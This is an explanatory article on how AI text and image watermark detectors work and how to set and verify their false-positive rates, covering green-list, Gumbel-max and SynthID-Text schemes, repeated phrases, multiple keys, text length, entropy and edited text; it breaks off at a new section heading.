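# Detecting AI watermarks with a controlled false-positive rate

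## What does a watermark detector test, and what is its false-positive rate?

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the words that a language model chooses. The model's operator uses a secret number, called the key, to create the pattern as the model writes. The text contains no extra characters and reads like any other text, but software with the key can test for the pattern. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, gave the first public account of such a scheme in his November 2022 talk *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. Google later put a watermark of this kind into its chatbot Gemini, and Anthropic adopted a version of Google's method for its Claude models in 2026.

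A watermark detector can miss a watermark that is present or report one that is absent. The second mistake can harm people. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) give the examples of a student wrongly accused of cheating in an exam and a user wrongly accused of producing fake news. Anyone who acts on a detector's output therefore needs to know its false-positive rate, which is the share of unwatermarked texts that it flags.

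Researchers and companies both treat a low false-positive rate as a practical requirement. The call for papers for WMARK, a watermarking workshop held at the machine-learning conference ICLR on 27 April 2025, listed "low false positive rates" as a topic under industry requirements and publicly detectable watermarking as a topic under security, but set no formal problem. The workshop drew 61 submissions, according to *Highlights from the First ICLR 2025 Watermarking Workshop* (2025). One of its speakers, Mauro Barni of the University of Siena, urged the field to use statistically grounded measures in evaluations.

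### How the mark gets into the text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 or more. A sampler, a small program outside the model, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. If the model gives "cold" a probability of 0.6 and "wet" 0.4, the sampler will pick "cold" about six times out of ten.

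Watermarking alters that draw. The sampler feeds the key and the last h tokens (the watermark's context window) into a function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The same key and tokens always give the same output, so a detector with the key can recompute it from the text without the model or the user's prompt.

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues use this output to split the vocabulary at each step into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. The sampler then adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token. With δ = 2, a green token's weight relative to a red one rises about sevenfold. This makes a green token more likely to be chosen when several words would fit about equally well, but has little effect when one word is nearly certain. The detector rebuilds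 the green list at each position and counts the green tokens.

Unlike the green list, Aaronson's scheme, now known as the Gumbel-max watermark, does not change the model's probabilities. For each token in the vocabulary, the keyed function produces a number r between 0 and 1, and the sampler picks the token with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave it. Take "cold" and "wet" again, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and suppose r is 0.5 for "cold" and 0.8 for "wet". Then 0.5^(1/0.6) is about 0.31 and 0.8^(1/0.4) is about 0.57, so the sampler picks "wet". After a different phrase, the values of r differ and the sampler may pick "cold". Over many keys, it picks "cold" exactly 60% of the time, as it would without the watermark. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TextSeal* that the drawback is that the same prompt and key always produce the same answer.

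Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe, uses a knockout tournament:

1. The keyed function gives every token in the vocabulary a value of 0 or 1 in each of m layers.
2. The sampler draws 2^m candidates from the model's probabilities. With m = 3 that is eight candidates, and a likely token can appear several times.
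3. It pairs them at random and keeps, from each pair, the candidate with the higher value in layer 1. It breaks ties at random.
4. It pairs the survivors again, compares their values in layer 2, and goes on until one token is left. That token goes into the text.

Dathathri and colleagues mostly use 30 layers and a context window of four tokens. Running the 30-layer tournament directly would take about a billion draws for each token, so they also describe a faster vectorised calculation. With two candidates per match, the tournament leaves the model's average probabilities unchanged, as Gumbel-max does.

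All of these schemes need entropy, meaning more than one plausible next token. In Gumbel-max, for example, when the sampler picks a token to which the model gave probability p, that token's r averages 1/(1 + p). This average is 0.91 when p = 0.1, but falls to 0.5 when p = 1, the same as in text with no watermark.

### The hypothesis test

A detector tests the null hypothesis that the text was produced without this watermark. It computes a score for how closely the text agrees with the key, then converts the score into a p-value, which is the probability of a score at least that high if the null hypothesis is true. The operator fixes a level in advance, say one in a million, and flags the text when the p-value falls below it. This is equivalent to setting a threshold on the score. If the p-values are correct, the level is also the false-positive rate.

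The detection rate is the share of watermarked texts that the detector flags. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated 200-token passages with half the vocabulary green and set the threshold at about 128 green tokens, four standard deviations above the 100 expected in unwatermarked text. At that threshold, the detector caught 98.4% of the watermarked passages, with a stated false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. A higher threshold would lower both rates. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without its false-positive rate, and researchers choose very different ones. Dathathri and colleagues compare watermarks at a false-positive rate of 1%, while Fernandez and colleagues use 1 in 100,000.

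Calculating the false-positive rate before trying the detector on human writing relies on assuming that the words are statistically independent of the keyed numbers. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) explain this assumption in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. A person or another AI model without the key can choose words that agree with it only by luck. Li and colleagues then look for a quantity whose distribution under the null hypothesis stays the same whatever probabilities a model might have given to the next token. The detector needs such a quantity because whoever runs it usually has no access to the prompt and could not reconstruct those probabilities.

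In the scheme of *ClockMark* (2026), the randomness behind the false-positive rate comes from the key. For any fixed text, a randomly drawn key gives a p-value at or below a level α with probability exactly α. This requires no assumptions about how people write. In practice, a company keeps one key in use, so running the detector again on an accused student's essay gives the same score. The false-positive rate describes what happens across many texts or many possible keys.

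### Detectors that judge style

Most of the "AI detectors" that schools have used work without a watermark key. They look for phrasing that is more common in machine text than in human text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives overuse of the word "quietly" as an example. This method doesn't fix the false-positive rate in advance, so developers have to estimate it from samples of human writing, and the estimate may be wrong for writers who differ from the sample. Dathathri and colleagues note that such detectors may flag non-native speakers more often.

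Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) found in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that developers' reported error rates for these detectors rest on limited datasets and typically do not fall below 1 in 1,000. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier because of its low accuracy. Turnitin acknowledged in 2023 that its software, which many universities use, wrongly flags about 4% of human sentences, according to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*. This per-sentence rate cannot be compared directly with a rate for whole documents, but Turnitin itself warns universities not to treat a result as the sole basis for action against a student.

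According to LLF National Law Firm's *When AI Detectors Fail* (2026), Adelphi University in New York disciplined a student for allegedly using AI on a history essay. He sued, and a state judge reversed the penalty and ordered the university to expunge his record. The firm sells legal help to accused students, so its broader judgment of detection software is hardly neutral. But the plagiarism consultant Jonathan Bailey made a related complaint, calling the tools "black boxes" in The College Fix's *Plagiarism expert warns of AI false positives following Adelphi University lawsuit*.

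A watermark test is easier to defend than a style detector because anyone can check the calculation that links its score to its error rate. However, it can only find text from a model that used the matching key, whereas a style detector can flag output from any model.

### What the scores look like without a watermark

For the green list, the null distribution is that of a biased coin. Each token has probability γ of being green, so the number of green tokens S among T tokens follows a binomial distribution with parameters T and γ. The p-value for an observed count s is the probability of s or more:

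P(S ≥ s) = Σ C(T, k) γ^k (1 − γ)^(T − k), summed over k from s to T.

C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of T. Fernandez and colleagues write the same sum as a regularised incomplete beta function, I_γ(s, T − s + 1), which standard software evaluates directly.

For Gumbel-max, the detector uses the key to find a number r for each token, then sums −ln(1 − r) over the text. A token with r = 0.5 adds 0.69 and one with r = 0.99 adds 4.6, so a few very high values can add a lot to the sum. In text without the watermark, r is uniform between 0 and 1, so each term follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The sum of T independent terms then follows a Gamma(T, 1) distribution, with mean T and variance T. The p-value for a sum s is Γ(T, s)/Γ(T), where Γ(T, s) is the upper incomplete gamma function. Each token also has its own p-value, 1 − r, and *FissionGuard* (Wei, Bao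 and colleagues, 2026) builds its method from such token-level values.

Li and colleagues derived a score that detected more watermarked text than Aaronson's sum in their experiments. The false-positive rate can still be controlled when the score changes, because the distribution of r in unwatermarked text is known and the threshold for any function of r can be calculated from it.

SynthID-Text's basic score is the average of the 0s and 1s that the key assigns to the text, with m values for each of T tokens. Without the watermark, each value is a fair coin toss, so the average has mean 1/2 and standard deviation √(1/(4mT)). *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on the research blog Blopig, gives this formula. The number of 1s is binomial with parameters mT and 1/2, so an exact test is possible here too. Dathathri and colleagues also describe other scoring functions, some of which detect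 the watermark better, but these need their own null distributions.

These distributions give the following values for a text of 200 tokens. The last column is the score at which the exact false-positive rate drops to one in a million or less.

| Watermark | Score | Expected without watermark | Standard deviation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, γ = 0.25 | Green tokens | 50 | 6.1 | 82 |
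| Gumbel-max | Sum of −ln(1 − r) | 200 | 14.1 | about 275 |
| SynthID-Text, m = 30 | Average value | 0.5 | 0.0065 | about 0.531 |

The stated false-positive rate assumes that the values at different positions are independent. Repeated phrases break that assumption, so the real rate can be higher. In *ByteMark* (2026), a score that counted every repetition flagged 5.1% of human-written Chinese texts at a threshold with a stated rate of 2.28%.

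### One text, two verdicts

Suppose a detector finds 80 green tokens in a text of 200, with γ = 0.25. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure the surprise with a z-score, the distance from the expected count in standard deviations:

z = (s − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)) = (80 − 50) / √37.5 = 4.90.

They then treat z as a draw from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which gives a p-value of about 4.8 in 10 million. The exact binomial sum gives about 2.2 in a million, more than four times as much. (The sum has to include the probability of exactly 80 green tokens. Starting at 81 would halve the result.)

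At a level of one in a million, the normal approximation flags this text and the exact test does not. The exact test requires at least 82 green tokens to flag a text, while the approximation requires only 80. An operator who relied on the approximation would advertise a false-positive rate of one in a million when the real rate was 2.2 in a million.

The bell curve approximates the middle of a binomial distribution well but fits its far tail poorly, and a detector with a very low false-positive rate has its threshold in that tail. With γ = 0.25 the binomial distribution is skewed, so high counts are more common than under the bell curve. The error is worse for short texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give a p-value of 6 in 100 trillion for a watermarked passage with 28 green tokens out of 36. The binomial sum gives about 5 in 100 billion, which is hundreds of times larger. Both values are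 small enough that the verdict on that passage would not change, but a p-value with an error this large is unsuitable for setting a threshold.

The problem is worse for Gumbel-max because its individual terms have no upper limit. At 200 tokens, a normal approximation puts the one-in-a-million threshold near 267 instead of 275, and more than seven in a million unwatermarked texts would exceed the lower threshold. The exact formulas take almost no computation, so there is little reason to use the approximation at such low false-positive rates.

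### What a p-value does not tell

The exact p-value, 2.2 in a million, is the probability that a text without a watermark has 80 or more green tokens. It is not the probability that the author is innocent. If a school ran the detector on a large enough archive of essays from 1990, one of them would eventually reach 80 green tokens. Its p-value would also be 2.2 in a million, but the chance that a watermarked model wrote it would be zero. Calculating the probability that a flagged text is watermarked also requires the detection rate and the share of watermarked texts among those checked. When a detector runs on billions of items, that share can largely determine the answer.

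A detected watermark does not prove that an AI authored the text. If a person writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every word of the English version, so the whole translation carries the mark. Anthropic accepts that its test cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detected mark as "not fully conclusive". A high p-value does not rule out AI use either. The author may have used a model with a different key or no watermark, or may have paraphrased the output until too little of the pattern was left to detect.

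## Why can the real false-positive rate exceed the stated one?

A stated false-positive rate comes from a formula whose assumptions about ordinary writing may be false. Researchers had hardly checked these assumptions until 2023. In *Three Bricks*, Fernandez and colleagues point out that earlier studies tested detectors on only about 500 unwatermarked texts. A detector that wrongly flags one text in 1,000 would raise no false alarms in about 61% of tests that size.

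### A million tests on Wikipedia

Fernandez and colleagues took 100,000 unwatermarked passages of 256 tokens from Wikipedia in several languages and tested them for green-list and Gumbel-max watermarks. They tested each passage under ten keys, which gave a million tests for every combination of watermark and context window. With the z-test that earlier papers had used, the detectors flagged far more passages than the stated false-positive rates allowed.

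The excess shrank as the context window h grew. But h would have to be well above 8 for the z-test to give reliable p-values, and a window that long makes the watermark fragile, because changing one word also alters the keyed numbers for the next h tokens.

Part of the error came from the normal approximation. Replacing it with the exact binomial and gamma tests brought the measured rates closer to the stated ones. The measured rates were still too high because the exact tests also assume that every token is an independent draw.

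### Repeated phrases

A token's score is a new random draw only if its context window is new, because a repeated window produces the same keyed numbers. If the token that follows is also the same, it gets the same score as before.

A text of 256 tokens might contain a long run of line breaks in which the same window and next token occur 80 times. With γ = 0.25, there is a one-in-four chance that the key makes this combination green. If it does, all 80 of those tokens are green, and the text has about 124 green tokens in total instead of the expected 64 that the formula gives. The exact binomial p-value for 124 is below one in a quadrillion, yet a quarter of all keys would produce a result like this. In a real case reported by Fernandez and colleagues, an unwatermarked text about a genus of insects, full of line breaks, had a p-value of 10^-21 with h = 2.

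They compared two fixes. A detector can skip every token whose window has already occurred, or skip a token only if that window and token have already occurred together. They recommend the second rule because it leaves more tokens to score and so catches more watermarked text. Under this rule, the 80 line breaks count once. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already described this rule but had not measured its effect.

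With exact tests and this form of deduplication, the measured rates matched the stated ones for every window length except h = 0, where the real rate stayed slightly too high. With h = 0, the key fixes a single green list for all text. If that list happens to include "the", "of" and the comma, scores rise in nearly every text, even when repeats within each text are skipped. This probably explains the remaining error.

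The experiment is most convincing down to a rate of about 1 in 100,000, where a million tests should give ten false alarms. At a rate of 1 in a million, the tests should give one false alarm, which is too few to distinguish a correct detector from one that is wrong by a factor of two. The tests also cover only 100,000 passages, each used ten times. Confidence in very low rates therefore still depends on the formula.

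### What the corrected test catches

Fernandez and colleagues then measured detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. They used 10,000 watermarked answers from Guanaco-7b, a small chatbot model from 2023. To imitate someone swapping in synonyms, they also replaced each token with a probability of 30%. The table gives their results for one fairly strong setting of each watermark.

| Watermark | h | Detection rate | After replacing 30% of tokens |
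|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, temperature 1.0 | 0 | 42% | 9% |
| Gumbel-max, temperature 1.0 | 1 | 66% | 20% |
| Gumbel-max, temperature 1.0 | 4 | 71% | 6% |
| Green list, δ = 3 | 0 | 58% | 20% |
| Green list, δ = 3 | 1 | 77% | 30% |
| Green list, δ = 3 | 4 | 76% | 3% |

A token keeps its original score only if it and the h tokens before it all survive the replacement. The chance is 0.7^(h+1), or 70% for h = 0, 49% for h = 1 and 17% for h = 4, which explains the collapse at h = 4. A window of zero should hold up best, but it makes the model repeat itself. Deduplication discards the repeats, which left about 100 tokens to score per answer, compared with 150 for the longer windows.

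These detection rates are for the calibrated detector. The paper gives none for the uncorrected test, so it's unclear how much the correction reduced detection. The rates also come from short answers by a small model, and longer answers from current models could give quite different results.

### One key, many texts

Deduplication removes repeats within a text but not the phrases that many texts share. Every key makes some of these phrases green. The effect cancels out when averaged over all possible keys, but it may not cancel out for the single key that a company keeps using.

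*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a key that raises the share of green tokens in ordinary text from 50% to 50.5%. The effect grows with text length, because over n scored tokens this bias moves the average z-score from 0 to 0.01√n. At a stated false-positive rate of one in a million, the real rate would be about 4 in a million for texts of 700 tokens, 9 in 100,000 for texts of 10,000 tokens, and nearly 6% for texts of 100,000 tokens.

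They address this by choosing the key carefully. For each combination of watermark and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), they tried 50 keys on 100 unwatermarked texts of 800 characters each. They kept the key whose p-values were closest to evenly spread between 0 and 1, as p-values should be when there is no watermark. They then confirmed on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents that the chosen keys' real false-positive rates matched the theoretical rates.

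The large check is the more persuasive step. Chance alone gives the average of 100 p-values a standard deviation of about 0.029. In the study, the standard deviations of the averages between keys were 0.029 to 0.044, so much of the apparent difference between good and bad keys was noise. A hundred short texts are also too few to show how a key behaves at a false-positive rate of one in a million.

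The problem grows when a detector scores a whole collection of texts at once. In *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, Fernandez (2025) tested whether a developer had trained one language model on the watermarked output of another. The trace is so faint that the test may need millions of tokens, but ordinary p-values became unreliable at about one million. Deduplicating across the whole collection made them reliable again. The test also had to skip windows that occurred in a watermarked prompt, since a model can copy from its prompt without having trained on the watermark.

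Even with deduplication, the false-positive rate can exceed the stated one for some watermarks. WaterMax generates several versions of a passage and keeps the one with the highest score, so the likely words in that version are green more often than expected by chance. A model never exposed to the watermark also predicts likely words, so it can favor green ones too. In their post-hoc study, Fernandez and colleagues found that the training test gave such a model a p-value of one in a million with WaterMax, compared with 0.93 with an ordinary green list.

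### Modelling the repeats

A detector can also keep the repeats and adjust its threshold for them. In the line-break example, counting all 80 copies leaves the expected number of green tokens at 64 but raises the standard deviation from 7 to 35, so a count of 124 is not unusual.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision*, turn this idea into a general model. They note that human writing needs it too: in *Julius Caesar*, Mark Antony keeps telling the crowd that Brutus is an honourable man. Their method works as follows:

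1. Group all positions in the text that have the same context window. These share the same random numbers.
2. Within each group, find the positions that also have the same next token. These share the same score.
3. Divide the text into the smallest groups whose scores are independent of one another, which Cai and colleagues call minimal units.
4. Give each unit a score and add up the scores.
5. Simulate the total for unwatermarked text with the same pattern of repeats, and set the threshold so that a share α of the simulated totals reaches it.

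The probability of a false alarm is then α for a randomly chosen key, provided that different windows produce independent random numbers. A particular key may still be biased across many texts.

For Gumbel-max, the model largely supports deduplicating combinations of a window and the token that follows it. Different tokens after the same window have independent scores, and repeats of the same combination add no information under the null hypothesis. In the cases where Cai and colleagues could derive an optimal rule, the rule counted each combination once.

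With the inverse-transform watermark, however, different tokens that follow the same window have related scores, even after the detector discards exact copies. The key puts the vocabulary in a random order and supplies a single number between 0 and 1, and the detector compares all of these tokens with that number. The best detector has to account for this relationship between scores.

### Trying many keys

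A company may want to know which user generated a text, and not just whether its model did. It can give each of M users a separate key and have the detector try them all. But the more keys it tries, the more likely it is that one of them will match by luck. If the smallest p-value is p, the overall p-value for M independent keys is

1 − (1 − p)^M.

If a detector tests a text against 1,000 users' keys, a smallest p-value of one in a million becomes an overall p-value of about 1 in 1,000. With a million users, it becomes 63%. For M users and a smallest p-value of p, the overall p-value is close to Mp when Mp is small. Mp is an upper limit even if the keys' scores are related.

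Fernandez and colleagues tested this with 1,000 simulated users, each of whom generated 100 watermarked texts averaging 149 tokens. They added keys without texts to simulate 10,000 users. They held the overall false-positive rate at one in a million, so with 10,000 users a single key had to reach a p-value of about one in 10 billion. The detector identified the right user for 69% of green-list texts with ten users and 55% with 10,000. For Gumbel-max, the share fell from 61% to 46%. The detector never named the wrong user because the threshold was so strict.

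When the threshold does not follow this correction, false alarms can rise instead. Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, tuned their thresholds on sample texts and did not calculate them for a stated rate. Their false-positive rate rose from 17.8% with 20 identities to 29.5% with 2,000. No one could use a detector with such rates to accuse anybody, but the direction is what the formula predicts. For Gumbel-max, they also prove that the false-positive rate with K keys and T tokens is at most

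1 − (1 − e^(T(1 − τ(1 − 1/e))))^K,

where τ is the threshold for the average score per token. This is the many-keys formula with an upper bound in place of p. An operator could put the exact gamma p-value there and get a tighter result.

Fu and Russell propose giving some tokens a common watermark and the rest a watermark specific to the user. The detector can test for the common watermark with one key, so the number of users does not affect that test. In a version that required both watermarks, the false-positive rate ranged from 9.5% to 17.3% and did not rise with the number of identities. But each watermark covers fewer tokens. With 2,000 identities, this version gave the right answer, including the right user, in 68.9% of cases, compared with 72.1% for the method that used every token to identify the user.

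### Detectors without a formula

Many image watermark detectors use a neural network to turn an image into a list of numbers, which they then compare with the key. Nobody can derive how a trained network's outputs will be distributed across ordinary photographs, so the null distribution has no exact formula.

*Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) examines three such detectors, Stable Signature, TrustMark and VideoSeal, on a million unwatermarked images. Their outputs were biased towards particular directions, whereas the usual p-value assumes that outputs centre on zero and point equally often in every direction. Across ten random keys, the measured false-positive rates still appeared to match the stated ones. But with a key chosen to match the bias, about 1% of images passed a threshold with a stated false-positive rate of one in a million.

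A correction called whitening subtracts the network's average output and rescales the rest so that its components are uncorrelated and equally variable. After whitening, the measured false-positive rates matched the stated ones for both the random and the worst-case keys on two collections of a million images. This confirms the correction only for rates down to about one in a million.

Tree-Ring hides a pattern in the random noise from which an image generator starts. Its detector estimates that noise from the finished image and assumes that an unwatermarked image would yield normally distributed noise. In a test on 1,300 photographs, this assumption failed and the p-values were abnormally low. Gaussian Shading avoids the problem by using encryption, which makes each recovered bit equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the image looks like.

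Error correction can also cause false alarms. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested four variants of TrustMark's own detector on untouched, compressed, shrunk and cropped versions of 85 unmarked images. Depending on the variant, 5.9% to 15.3% of the images had at least one version flagged as watermarked. The detector accepts any message that its error-correcting code can repair into a valid one, which is similar to trying a vast number of keys without correcting for the number tried. When the researchers instead required 74 of 100 bits to match one expected message, they saw no false alarms.

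Zero false alarms among 85 images is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate. If the real rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so at 95% confidence the real rate could be as high as about 3/n, or 3.5% for 85 images. Kazempourradi and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which gives 4.2%. The four versions of an image do not count as four independent tests because they tend to pass or fail together.

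Zhao and colleagues give 1 in 1,000 as a typical false-positive rate for comparing watermarks. Showing that a detector meets that rate takes about 3,000 independent unmarked items with no false alarms. Showing a rate of 1 in a million takes about 3 million, and a single false alarm raises that number to 4.7 million.

Teddy Furon, a watermarking researcher at the French institute Inria and a co-author of *Three Bricks*, argues that the scientific literature has underestimated how hard it is to estimate the probability of false alarms. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, published by the University of Edinburgh, Furon calls this estimation the main pitfall in using watermarks to detect AI-generated content.

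Even three million test items are enough to establish a false-positive rate only if they resemble the content the detector will be used on. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 85 images, including eight panoramas with an unusually wide range of brightness. TrustMark's detector raised false alarms on as many as three of those eight.

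## How much text does a detector need, and what if people wrote part of it?

At a fixed false-positive rate, a detector is more likely to find a watermark when the text contains more evidence of it. Evidence grows with the number of tokens the model generated and with how much choice it had in picking them. Sentences that a person wrote add tokens but no evidence, so they make the watermark harder to find.

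### Length

For a green list, a short formula estimates the number of tokens T that a detector needs. Let γ be the share of green tokens expected without a watermark and g the share in the watermarked text. Then

T ≈ [(z_α√(γ(1 − γ)) + z_β√(g(1 − g))) / (g − γ)]².

Here α is the false-positive rate and β is the share of watermarked texts the detector misses. A value drawn from a bell curve has probability α of falling more than z_α standard deviations above the mean, and z_β is defined the same way for β. The threshold has to be z_α standard deviations above the count expected without a watermark, and the count in a typical watermarked text has to be another z_β standard deviations above the threshold.

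With γ = 0.25, g = 0.5, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and a detection rate of 90%, the formula gives about 100 tokens. A stricter false-positive rate requires little extra text. A rate of 1 in a million takes about 117 tokens, and 1 in a billion takes about 168.

Human writing increases the required length far more. If a watermarked model chose only a fifth of the tokens, g falls to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.30, and the detector needs about 2,400 tokens. Halving the watermarked share roughly quadruples the required length, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between g and γ.

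This is a normal approximation, which is good enough for planning but not for setting thresholds. With the exact binomial threshold, 100 tokens give a detection rate of about 82%, and reaching 90% takes about 110 tokens. Real texts also differ in their green share, which helps explain why the green-list detector in *Three Bricks* missed about a quarter of answers with about 150 scorable tokens.

### Entropy

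The green share depends on how often the model had more than one plausible next token. Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, study watermarks that preserve the model's average probabilities, as Gumbel-max does. They prove that one token supplies, on average, no more evidence than its entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p are the model's probabilities for that token. Evidence here is the logarithm of the probability ratio of the observed token and keyed numbers with the watermark versus without it.

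A choice between "cold" with probability 0.6 and "wet" with probability 0.4 has an entropy of 0.67. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is only 0.056. A false-positive rate of one in a million requires total evidence of about ln(1,000,000) = 13.8. Even an ideal detector would therefore need about 21 tokens on average if every choice were like the first, or nearly 250 if every choice were like the second. If the model gives every token a probability of 1, the watermark can't be detected in text of any length.

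Watermarks are harder to detect in facts, code and lightly proofread text because the model has little choice of words. A question about the capital of France has one right answer, and the rules of a programming language determine many of the tokens in a program. A model that corrects the spelling in someone's essay copies almost every word, even though it generates the whole text. Anthropic lists short and proofread texts among the limits of its detector.

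The model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, matters for the same reason. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) tested Gumbel-max on a small open model, OPT-1.3B, at a false-positive rate of 1%. At a temperature of 0.7, about 50 tokens were enough to detect 99% of texts. At 0.5, most detectors needed about 100 tokens. At 0.1, the usual detectors missed about 60% of 400-token texts.

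An operator can partly make up for a shortage of text with more computation, by generating several drafts and choosing among them. Giboulot and Furon (2024), in *WaterMax*, calculate that choosing among whole texts would take more than three million drafts to reach a 96% detection rate at a false-positive rate of one in a million. If the model instead writes a 512-token text in nine chunks and picks the best of 15 drafts for each chunk, it reaches the same rate with about the computation needed for 15 full texts. The calculation assumes that nobody edits the text and that the drafts differ. When there is only one sensible answer, the drafts are nearly identical and extra computation helps little.

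### Better scores

A detector can also get more evidence from the same text. If it had the model's probabilities, it could use a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are with and without the watermark. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-positive rate is more likely to detect the watermark.

For Gumbel-max, suppose the detector looks only at the keyed number r of the token that appears in the text. Without a watermark, r has a constant density of 1 between 0 and 1. With the watermark, its density is

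f(r) = Σ r^(1/p − 1), summed over the model's possible next tokens.

For "cold" and "wet", the likelihood ratio is r^(2/3) + r^(3/2). An r of 0.9 is 1.79 times as likely with the watermark as without it, and an r of 0.2 is 0.43 times as likely. The test multiplies these ratios over the whole text.

But whoever runs the detector rarely knows p, and without it the detector also cannot make full use of the keyed numbers of the tokens the model did not choose. In the "cold" and "wet" example, r alone provides about 0.17 of evidence per token on average, a quarter of the maximum of 0.67 set by the entropy.

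In *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues choose a score without knowing the model's token probabilities. They assume only that no token ever has a probability above 1 − Δ. They find the distribution within this limit that makes detection hardest, then derive the score that makes the share of missed texts fall fastest in that case as the text gets longer. With Δ = 0.4, the hardest distribution has two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the score for each token in the text is ln(r^(2/3) + r^(3/2)).

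The operator still has to pick Δ. A poor choice lowers the detection rate but doesn't change the false-positive rate. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (Ma, 2026) avoids a single choice by averaging the likelihood ratio over many possible values of Δ and many ways of dividing the remaining probability. In simulations, the broadest version's miss rate was at most 0.8 percentage points higher than that of the best rule tested. But on text from two real models, an existing score usually separated watermarked from unwatermarked text better.

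### Edited text

Editing watermarked text leaves a mix of watermarked and unwatermarked tokens. In Li and colleagues' test of existing detectors on 400-token texts at a temperature of 0.3, the best detection rate was 87.8% before editing. Replacing 5% of the tokens with synonyms reduced it to 64.7%. Replacing the 5% of tokens that carried the strongest watermark signals reduced it to 30.2%, though an editor would need the key to find those tokens.

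Their alternative is a goodness-of-fit test, which compares the whole distribution of token scores with the one expected in unwatermarked text. It converts each r into a token p-value, 1 − r. Without a watermark, about 1% of these p-values fall below 0.01, 5% below 0.05, and so on. For every level x, the test measures how far the observed share F(x) exceeds x. One version uses

n(F(x) − x)² / (2x(1 − x)),

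where n is the number of tokens, and takes the largest value over all x. It leaves out the very smallest p-values so that one or two freak tokens cannot decide the result. Simulations of unwatermarked text then supply the threshold, which accounts for the search over x.

The advantage over a sum is clear in a text of 400 tokens where editing and low entropy have left only ten strong signals, all with p-values below 0.01. Chance alone would produce about four p-values that low. The detector finds about 14, and chance produces that many in fewer than one in 10,000 texts. Aaronson's sum rises only from 400 to about 446. The other 390 tokens vary enough at random that a sum this high occurs by chance in about one text in 80.

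Li and colleagues prove a general version of this for very long texts. They suppose that in a text of n tokens, a share n^(−p) still carries the watermark, and that the model leaves a probability of n^(−q) to tokens other than the most likely one. The likelihood-ratio test succeeds when q + 2p < 1, and no test can succeed when q + 2p > 1. Their goodness-of-fit test also succeeds when q + 2p < 1, without knowing the exponents p and q or the model's probabilities. The usual tests, which sum scores across tokens, succeed only when q + p < 1/2.

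For a text of 10,000 tokens with one token in ten still marked, p is 1/4. Detecting the watermark with a sum then requires the model to leave about 10% of its probability to tokens other than the most likely one, while the goodness-of-fit test requires about 1%. The theory ignores constant factors, so these figures are only orders of magnitude.

The benefit of goodness-of-fit tests depends on temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the best one missed about 30% of unedited 400-token texts, half as many as the sum-based tests. At 0.7, it did slightly worse than Aaronson's sum on edited texts. When the model wrote new poems, the goodness-of-fit test could still detect the watermark with 38.9% of tokens randomly replaced, nearly the same as the 38.6% for Aaronson's sum.

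*On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such tests using three open models and three watermarks. It left out the green list because each token has only two possible scores, so counting the green tokens already uses all the information. The table shows, for some of the tests, the percentage of watermarked texts missed at a false-positive rate of 1%.

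| Watermark | Temperature | Tokens | Best summed score | Truncated test of Li and colleagues | Anderson–Darling | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 0.3 | 200 | 18.5 | 21.0 | 15.5 | 18.5 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.3 | 400 | 15.1 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.7 | 400 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| SynthID-Text | 0.3 | 200 | 58.8 | 61.6 | 53.5 | 36.4 |
| SynthID-Text | 0.3 | 400 | 44.4 | 25.0 | 24.5 | 10.4 |
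| SynthID-Text | 0.7 | 400 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The large gains at low temperature come partly from repetition. Models repeat themselves more at low temperatures, and the repeated scores distort the distribution in a way that these tests detect. With the repeats removed, the tests did about as well as the sums. The gains are less useful than they look because repeats in human writing can cause false alarms. On 1,000 human texts, the tests' false-positive rates ranged from 0.4% to 1.5%. That is close to the intended 1%, but 1,000 texts are too few to check much lower rates.

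No test was best for every kind of edit. After 20% of the words were deleted from SynthID-Text output, the best sum-based test missed 6.0% of texts, Anderson–Darling missed 6.1% and chi-squared missed 12.6%.

### Searching for a marked passage

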